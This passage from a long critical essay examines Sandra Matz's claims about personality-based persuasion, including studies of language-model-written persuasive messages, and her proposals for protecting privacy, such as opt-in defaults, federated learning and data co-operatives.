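Matz ran her savings trial with her colleagues Joe Gladstone and Robert Farrokhnia and the American nonprofit SaverLife. The trial measured personality with questionnaires rather than predicting it. As she described it on Coaching for Leaders, the participants had agreed to the questionnaires and had less than $100 in savings, and SaverLife challenged them to save another $100 within a month. Agreeable people received emails about keeping their loved ones safe. A comparison group received SaverLife's own message, which the nonprofit had spent years improving.

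Matz says that about 60 percent more people reached the $100 goal with matched messages. Chip Chick's *You're More Likely To Save Money When Your Savings Goals Match Your Dominant Personality Traits* (2023) reports that, among people who opened the emails, 11.4 percent reached it with matched messages and 7.42 percent with SaverLife's standard message. That is an increase of 54 percent, or about four more people per hundred. The odds rose by 60 percent, which may be where Matz's figure comes from.

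Among people who opened the emails, 7.85 percent of those sent mismatched messages and 7.46 percent of those sent randomly chosen ones succeeded. The trial provides better evidence for matching than the Facebook experiments do, because matched messages did better than a good ordinary message, and messages about personal goals did no better than the ordinary one unless they suited the reader.

The main weakness is that the rates leave out everyone who ignored the emails. Earth.com's *People save more money when their goals fit their personality* (2023) reports that about 3 percent of those people reached the goal, close to the 3.4 percent in a group that received no emails. People who open an email about saving are probably keener to save, and if the different messages attracted different kinds of people, the groups were no longer comparable. The benefit is also smaller when averaged over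 all recipients. If, hypothetically, one person in five opened the email, a gain of four percentage points among openers would be less than one point overall.

Most savings emails do far less. The 2025 study *Can reminder emails compel Americans to save?* tested seven email campaigns in an experiment with nearly 2 million customers of an American bank. The emails raised the share who made a one-time deposit by an average of 0.05 percentage points, and the best campaign raised it by 0.13. The two studies are hard to compare, since the bank's customers had not joined a savings program and the researchers counted any deposit rather than $100. But the results make a large gain from a few emails look unusual, which is a good reason to repeat the SaverLife trial with more people. The bank's best campaign was also personalized, but it used customers' recent saving instead of their personalities.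 It reminded those who had not saved in the past week and congratulated those who had.

### Seeing someone else's news feed

Matz also thinks profiling could make people more open-minded. She told Cox that she has no idea what a fifty-year-old Republican farmer in Ohio sees each day or how he forms his opinions on immigration or abortion. Facebook knows what he sees, so it could offer an "explorer mode" that showed her his feed instead of her own.

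Nobody has tested this proposal. Matz suspects people would not use it often, because seeing what they already like is more comfortable, but she wants them to have the option. She also worries that it could backfire. If the farmer's feed appalled her, she might become more set in her views and feel disgust rather than empathy. She would therefore like the feature to focus on the person rather than on one contested topic.

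The closest evidence supports her caution. In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that shared messages from the other political side. After a month, the Republicans had become more conservative, while the Democrats had hardly changed. In a study published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content in thousands of Facebook users' feeds for three months, with no measurable effect on their political attitudes. A feed swap might do better because people would choose it and would see a person's whole life rather than just political posts. But the farmer would have to agree too, since his feed would show strangers a good deal about him.

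### Messages written by language models

In 2017, designers had to write every version of an ad. Matz explained on Outthinkers, a podcast about business strategy, that a company can now automate the whole process. A language model can estimate a customer's traits, write a message to suit them and improve it based on the customer's response. This makes matched messages cheap to produce, so even a small gain could be worth pursuing.

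*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies of the writing step, with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to a person's psychological profile were more influential than messages it had not tailored. However, the researchers mostly asked people how persuasive they found the messages, and a person can find an ad persuasive without buying anything. Simchon and colleagues likewise found that people rated political ads somewhat more persuasive when the ads suited their personality.

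Personalization seems less effective in tests of political opinions. In an experiment published by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in 2024, GPT-4 wrote messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the recipient's demographic and political details. The messages changed people's minds, but the tailored ones worked no better than the best generic ones. In an earlier study, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that messages chosen to suit the recipient had a clear advantage, but mainly on one of the two policies they tested. According to MIT Sloan, the benefits were even smaller in their second experiment. Matching on several characteristics also worked no better than matching on one, which counts against the idea that a richer profile brings more influence.

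*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result in favor of personalization. In the study, 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without them, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The facts were demographic, so the study does not test whether knowing someone's personality helps. It is also weak evidence that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the clear advantage with them and the uncertain one without them may not really differ.

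In a much larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization made language models only slightly more persuasive, adding less than half a point, on average, on a 100-point scale of agreement. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain had conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues. Other methods had larger effects. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

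Current evidence suggests that most of the persuasion comes from the argument, or what looks like one, and that knowing the recipient's traits adds a little. This could change, because the models in these experiments had only brief information about each person, whereas a chatbot that someone has used for years may have far more. The models of late 2026 are also more capable than GPT-4.

Personalization and argument are also harder to separate in a conversation. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model's replies were personal because they addressed the reasons each person had given for believing the theory, but it didn't need to predict anyone's character. There is less need to infer what people think from their Likes when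 they can be asked directly.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Adapting a message to its audience is not wrong in itself. Matz gives the example of a child who knows to ask each parent for candy in a different way. Her political example is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's moral values. American liberals tend to emphasize care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. A liberal who wants to persuade a conservative that immigration is good will usually talk about fairness, because that convinces liberals.

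In 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Only 9 percent appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do. Conservatives did no better at writing arguments to persuade liberals. Arguments that did use the other side's values were more persuasive. Matz thinks algorithms may be better than people at writing such arguments because they have no ideology of their own to interfere. However, the people who instruct these algorithms usually have an ideology.

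Matz says that reframing can count either as manipulation, because it tries to convince people of something they might not otherwise believe, or as a real effort to see things from their point of view. Every successful argument changes someone's mind, so that is too broad a test of manipulation. A more useful test is whether the reason is true, relevant to the decision, and one the speaker would be willing to give openly. For example, a campaign can tell conservatives that skilled immigrants found companies and tell liberals that a visa rule is unfair. Both groups can check the claims, and the campaign could give both arguments to everyone.

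Exploiting a moment of weakness fails that test. Matz mentions a news story that Facebook predicted which teenagers were anxious or depressed and offered them to advertisers. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on an internal Facebook document about identifying when young people felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people by their emotional state. An ad timed for such a moment would work because the teenager was least able to judge it.

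It helps when companies are open about profiling, as Hilton was in one of Matz's own projects. The hotel chain invited travelers to connect their social media profiles, told them how the process worked and gave them a "traveler profile" with vacation suggestions in return. Cambridge ran the algorithm, so Hilton never saw the data. But telling people that they are being targeted does not necessarily protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings alongside political ads matched to their personality, and the matched ads were still more persuasive.

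Another of Matz's examples changes the content of an argument, not only its framing. She described research in which Republicans took climate change more seriously when they heard that the solution was less government and lower taxes, and said that Democrats then took it less seriously. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, hearing about a free-market solution made Republicans more willing to accept the science, but Democrats' views hardly changed. Describing the solution means making a claim about what a government will do, so a politician who promises deregulation to Republicans and stricter rules to Democrats is lying to at least one group.

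## Privacy, choice and who should control the data

In Matz's class on the ethics of data, a couple of students always say that they have nothing to hide and that the services they get are worth the loss of privacy. Farnam Street's *Why privacy matters even if you have nothing to hide* traces a version of this argument to an 1888 novel by Henry James. Matz told The Jordan Harbinger Show that she partly understands this view, since people who have tried to protect their data and failed may feel they might as well give up.

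Matz's answer starts with how long data lasts. Once a company has someone's records, she says, it is almost impossible to get them back. She admits that companies do not keep everything. A firm can turn months of location readings into a list of places and delete the readings. But the list is the revealing part, and storage is so cheap that keeping it is usually profitable. Her argument only requires that the records outlast the promises the company made when it collected them.

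Those promises depend on whoever is in charge, and that can change quickly. Matz told Kawasaki that even if today's executives refused to share data with a government, the government could replace them with people who would. Bankruptcy can also give data a new owner. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million customers. A drug company won the first auction, and then a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder outbid it. Customers could delete their accounts, but they had no say in who bought the remaining data.

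Data that is harmless under one set of laws can also be dangerous under another. Matz's main American example is abortion after the end of *Roe v. Wade*, when a woman's records might show that she searched for advice about a pregnancy, traveled to another state, visited a clinic, and then stopped searching. In Nebraska in 2022, police got a warrant for Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills. Both later went to jail, the mother partly for providing an abortion that was illegal under a state law older than the decision overturning *Roe*. The messages were explicit, so nobody had to infer anything, and the case therefore supports Matz's warning about stored data more than her warning about predicted traits.

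Matz also calls having nothing to hide a privilege, because other people are already in danger. In some countries, data that reveals a man's sexual orientation could expose him to the death penalty. Her argument is a good reason to consider a future loss that is hard to estimate, though some people may still decide that free maps and messages are worth the risk. Columbia Business School quotes her as calling that risk "a gamble that I personally wouldn't want to take".

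### Religious records in the Second World War

Matz's gravest example is the Holocaust. She says that where official records listed people's religion, the Nazis could go to city hall, look up who was Jewish and find them. Amsterdam's registry had listed residents' religion and address since 1851, as Mattheij recounts in *If you've got nothing to hide*. Just Tech's *During World War II, We Did Have Something to Hide* draws lessons about privacy from the Dutch resistance's 1943 attack on the registry. The attack destroyed only some of the records, and the Germans had already deported many of the city's Jews.

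Michael McCormick, a reader on Goodreads, repeats the book's comparison of the Netherlands, where records included religion and the Nazis murdered 78 percent of the Jews, with France, where records did not include religion and 25 percent died. Historians usually put the Dutch figure at about 75 percent, which is still far higher than the French one.

Registration explains only part of the difference. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who have compared the two countries in detail, emphasize who ran the deportations. In the Netherlands, the German police could act fairly freely under a civilian administration led by committed Nazis. In France, the Germans depended on the Vichy government and its police. Vichy helped to round up Jews, especially foreigners, but became less cooperative after public and church protests in the summer of 1942. Jews in France also had more places to flee to, including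 an unoccupied zone until November 1942, an area under Italian control, and neighboring Spain and Switzerland.

Survival also varied widely within the Netherlands, although towns across the country kept similar registers. Marnix Croes attributes some of this variation to how fiercely the local German police hunted people in hiding. France also had lists. From autumn 1940 the authorities there ordered Jews to register, and the Paris police used the resulting card file in the mass arrests of July 1942. The Germans gave a similar order in the Netherlands in 1941. The older Dutch records still mattered because officials could use them to check who had failed to comply.

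Matz misdates the end of German democracy. She told Kawasaki that Germany "was a democracy in 1938", and McCormick quotes the book as saying, "In 1938 Germany was a democracy. In 1939, it wasn't." Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by that summer the Nazis were the only legal party. The German census that asked whether each of a person's grandparents was Jewish took place in May 1939, according to Boing Boing's *The Nazis and your privacy* (2019), so the dictatorship had been in power for six years and collected the data itself.

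Matz's argument does not depend on the German date, because the Netherlands gives her the example she needs of a tolerant government collecting data and a murderous one taking it over. Its elected governments had kept the registers for decades, and the Germans gained control of them within days of invading in May 1940.

Matz thinks a government could find Jewish people even more easily today, because software can predict religion from what people post. These predictions would often be wrong about individuals, but a government intent on persecuting people might not care.

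### Jobs, loans and insurance

Matz worries about lost privacy largely because other people can act on what they learn about someone. Daniel Solove, a law professor, had earlier answered the "nothing to hide" argument in a similar way. He pointed out that institutions can make decisions about people using information they cannot see or correct.

Matz told Kawasaki about a man with bipolar disorder who answered an employer's personality test honestly. His neuroticism score was so high that companies rejected him for nearly every job that involved customers. Her account closely matches the case of Kyle Behm, an American student whom Cathy O'Neil describes in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Matz says companies passed the man's results to one another, whereas O'Neil describes Behm taking the same kind of test at one employer after another.

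Matz said that in his place she would probably have lied. Refusing to answer would not have helped. Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton reported in 2016 that people often thought worse of someone who declined to answer a question than of someone who admitted to bad behavior. This is a problem for leaving privacy to individual choice, because when most people disclose something, others take silence as an admission.

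The man's test was a questionnaire, so he had some control over his score. Matz expects predictions from digital footprints to be worse for applicants. Applicants can't easily change how often their phone runs out of battery, and they may never learn that an employer has scored them, let alone that the score is wrong.

Her example of banks refusing loans to agreeable people, which Publishers Weekly mentions, is more hypothetical. In a 2018 paper, she and Gladstone found that agreeable people had more money trouble, apparently because they cared less about money, and that the link was strongest among people with low incomes. A bank that relied on the trait would reject many agreeable people who would have repaid, including well-off people whose agreeableness hardly affects their finances.

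Matz told Harbinger that people can check a lending model for discrimination without understanding how it works, by looking at whether women, for example, get fewer loans. This check is useful for groups that the law protects, but it would not help agreeable or disorganized people unless somebody thought to look at those traits, and discrimination law generally does not cover personality.

An insurer that targets anxious people with ads limits their choices less than a company that rejects applicants, because people who see an ad can still say no. In her summary of the book, Matz argues that even if the expensive policy suits them, they "didn't make the decision to buy life insurance alone". But few people make such decisions alone, and targeted messages tend to have small effects. Her argument about exclusion is therefore stronger. The EU's AI Act lists hiring, credit scoring and the pricing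 of life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI, and places extra duties on the companies involved.

### Why consent is not enough

Matz knows these risks well, but she still clicks "accept all" when she is in a hurry. She told Cox that she does check the permissions of new phone apps, since a weather app, for example, doesn't need her photographs. But she uses WhatsApp because few of her friends are on Signal, even though Signal collects less information about its users.

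Part of her explanation is that people usually have to accept most of the tracking or do without the service. The convenience is immediate, while the harm is distant and uncertain. People also lack time, and Matz says reading the terms of every app would be a full-time job. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would need more than 200 hours a year. That is about five weeks of full-time work, so Matz exaggerates, but hardly anyone would spend that long reading policies.

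Matz wants schools to teach how data works but doubts that this would solve the problem. Even a well-informed person cannot know what future software will infer from their data, and removing names offers little protection. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the card payments of 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of those people.

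### Opt-in defaults and smaller companies

Matz wants the law to change the default, so that companies can use people's data only if those people have chosen to share it. Defaults can make a large difference. Since 2021 iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people have refused. Matz points out that Apple still collects data itself, so the change strengthened its own position.

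European law already contains a version of her proposal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, a company that relies on consent must get it through an active step, not a pre-ticked box. One result is the cookie banners that Matz clicks away. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the "reject all" button from a banner's first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. An opt-in rule therefore helps only if refusing is as easy as agreeing and people who refuse can still use the service. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay or accept fully personalized ads. Meta later agreed to offer Europeans a less personalized option from January 2026.

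The United States has left most regulation of personal data to the states. About twenty have general privacy laws, but these usually require consent only for sensitive data and let companies use other data until the person opts out. Some states go further. Washington requires companies to get consent before collecting health data that they do not need to provide a service, and Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data.

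Matz also supports breaking up large technology companies, so that no single firm can combine someone's messages, searches and movements into a full profile. She answers the objection that smaller firms would innovate less by saying that nobody knows this and that constraints often lead companies to innovate in other ways. She told Cox that she had become more optimistic about antitrust law, though she told Harbinger that a breakup was "a hard sell".

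American courts have since disappointed her hopes in two major cases. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and in November another judge rejected the government's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. The Google judge also ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors, which may help competition but does not reduce the number of firms that hold data. A breakup would have a similar weakness if the new companies could still buy each other's data. The EU has addressed this more directly through its Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has barred the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent.

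### Federated learning

Matz prefers a technical solution, federated learning, which lets a company train a model without collecting the raw data. It usually works as follows:

1. The company's server sends the current model to a selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, which slightly changes the numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output.
3. The phone sends back the changes to the weights. The data stays where it is.
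4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to phones with more data, and applies the average to the shared model.
5. The server sends out the improved model, and the process starts again.

Suppose three phones hold 100, 100 and 200 voice recordings, and training on each phone's recordings changes one weight by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5 respectively. The server adds (100 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.5) / 400, or 0.275, to that weight in the shared model.

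Matz's example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. She says Apple sends the model to people's phones rather than collecting their speech. This is true of only some parts of Siri, such as the feature that recognizes the owner's voice. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors had heard private conversations while reviewing Siri recordings. Apple apologized and now keeps recordings only from users who agree, but it still uses transcripts of requests to improve Siri.

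The model updates that phones send back can also reveal the data behind them. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han recovered images and pieces of text by starting with random noise and adjusting it until it produced the same update as the hidden data. Companies can make this much harder by masking the updates so that the server can recover only their sum, or by adding random noise to them, though the noise makes the model less accurate.

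Kawasaki asked what would happen if Apple's next chief executive abandoned the system. Matz replied that she worries most about data a company already holds, because a new leader can search it immediately. She said that if Apple changed its policy, the change would be public and people could decide whether to keep using its products. This is an advantage only if outsiders can check what the phones send.

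Federated learning does less to limit influence. An insurer's app could work out on the phone that the user is anxious and show them the most expensive policy, without sending any personal data to the company. The user would keep some privacy but face the same sales pitch. Matz argues that profiling threatens choice as well as privacy, which implies that companies also need limits on how they use their models. She would like federated learning to be mandatory, but neither the EU nor the United States generally requires it.

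### Data co-operatives

Federated learning leaves the company to decide what the model is for, whereas data co-operatives would give that power to the people who supply the data. In the book's epilogue, which Morris quotes, Matz calls for "a collective data infrastructure that benefits all of us". Her main example is MIDATA, a Swiss co-operative founded in 2015 that handles mostly health data.

Anyone can open an account with the co-operative MIDATA and deposit copies of their medical records. Account holders decide who may use which data and for what purpose, and they can withdraw it at any time. They do not automatically become owners, but according to the co-operative's home page, *My Data*, they may become members and "thereby control the cooperative". Members have a say through a general assembly, and the co-operative puts any profit back into the platform.

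Matz's favorite MIDATA project concerns multiple sclerosis, a disease that varies greatly from one patient to another. One person's records reveal little about it, so patients and healthy volunteers pool theirs. The Datasphere Initiative's *MIDATA* lists the project as Mitrends and describes it as research with "citizen-controlled data". Matz also says that the co-operative can tell a patient's doctor which treatments have worked for similar patients. She gives no results for this, and such advice needs care because patients who did well on a drug may already have had a milder form of the disease.

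MIDATA was still active in 2026. Online Info .ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, a company listing from June of that year, describes its purpose as nonprofit and as covering education data as well as health data. A search found no current number of members or accounts. A different Swiss project suggests the scale medical research can reach. In January, SPHN's *Clinical data from 800,000 patients unlocked* (2026) announced a catalog of hospital data that took eight years of national effort to assemble. Hospitals record such data during treatment, whereas a co-operative has to persuade people to join one by one.

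Kawasaki objected that a medical co-operative does nothing about the data he leaves with Apple and social media companies. Matz replied that people could also pool their Facebook data and threaten to leave together unless the company protected their privacy better. She said Facebook might ignore one user, but ten million would be in a better position. Ten million is about 0.3 percent of Facebook's more than 3 billion users. They would also have to leave friends behind, which is why Matz stays on WhatsApp. A smaller group may have more power over a company that depends on it.

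Matz describes an American co-operative in which Uber drivers pool their data to find better routes and avoid exhaustion. It is a counterexample to one Goodreads reader's doubt that the Swiss model would work in "capitalist USA". The EU's Data Governance Act, which took effect in 2023, legally recognizes data co-operatives and requires them to register and stay neutral, but it does not make companies negotiate with them.

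Co-operatives also offer limited protection against the danger in Matz's wartime example. MIDATA keeps its members' data in what she calls a "collective vault", and a hostile government could seize that data no matter who owned it. Matz suggests that co-operatives could let companies analyze data in a secure place without receiving copies, which would protect members from the companies but not from the state.

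None of these remedies retrieves data that companies have already sold. Matz illustrates the danger with the case of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey. In 2020 a lawyer who had brought a case before her came to her home and murdered her son. Matz says he found the family through data brokers, which buy and sell personal records. A 2022 law lets federal judges have such information removed, and Matz asks why everyone else should not have the same protection. She also proposes taxing data brokers. California has come closest to what she wants. Since August 2026, registered brokers there have had to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website, but the requests do not cover data that a company such as Facebook collected from its own users.
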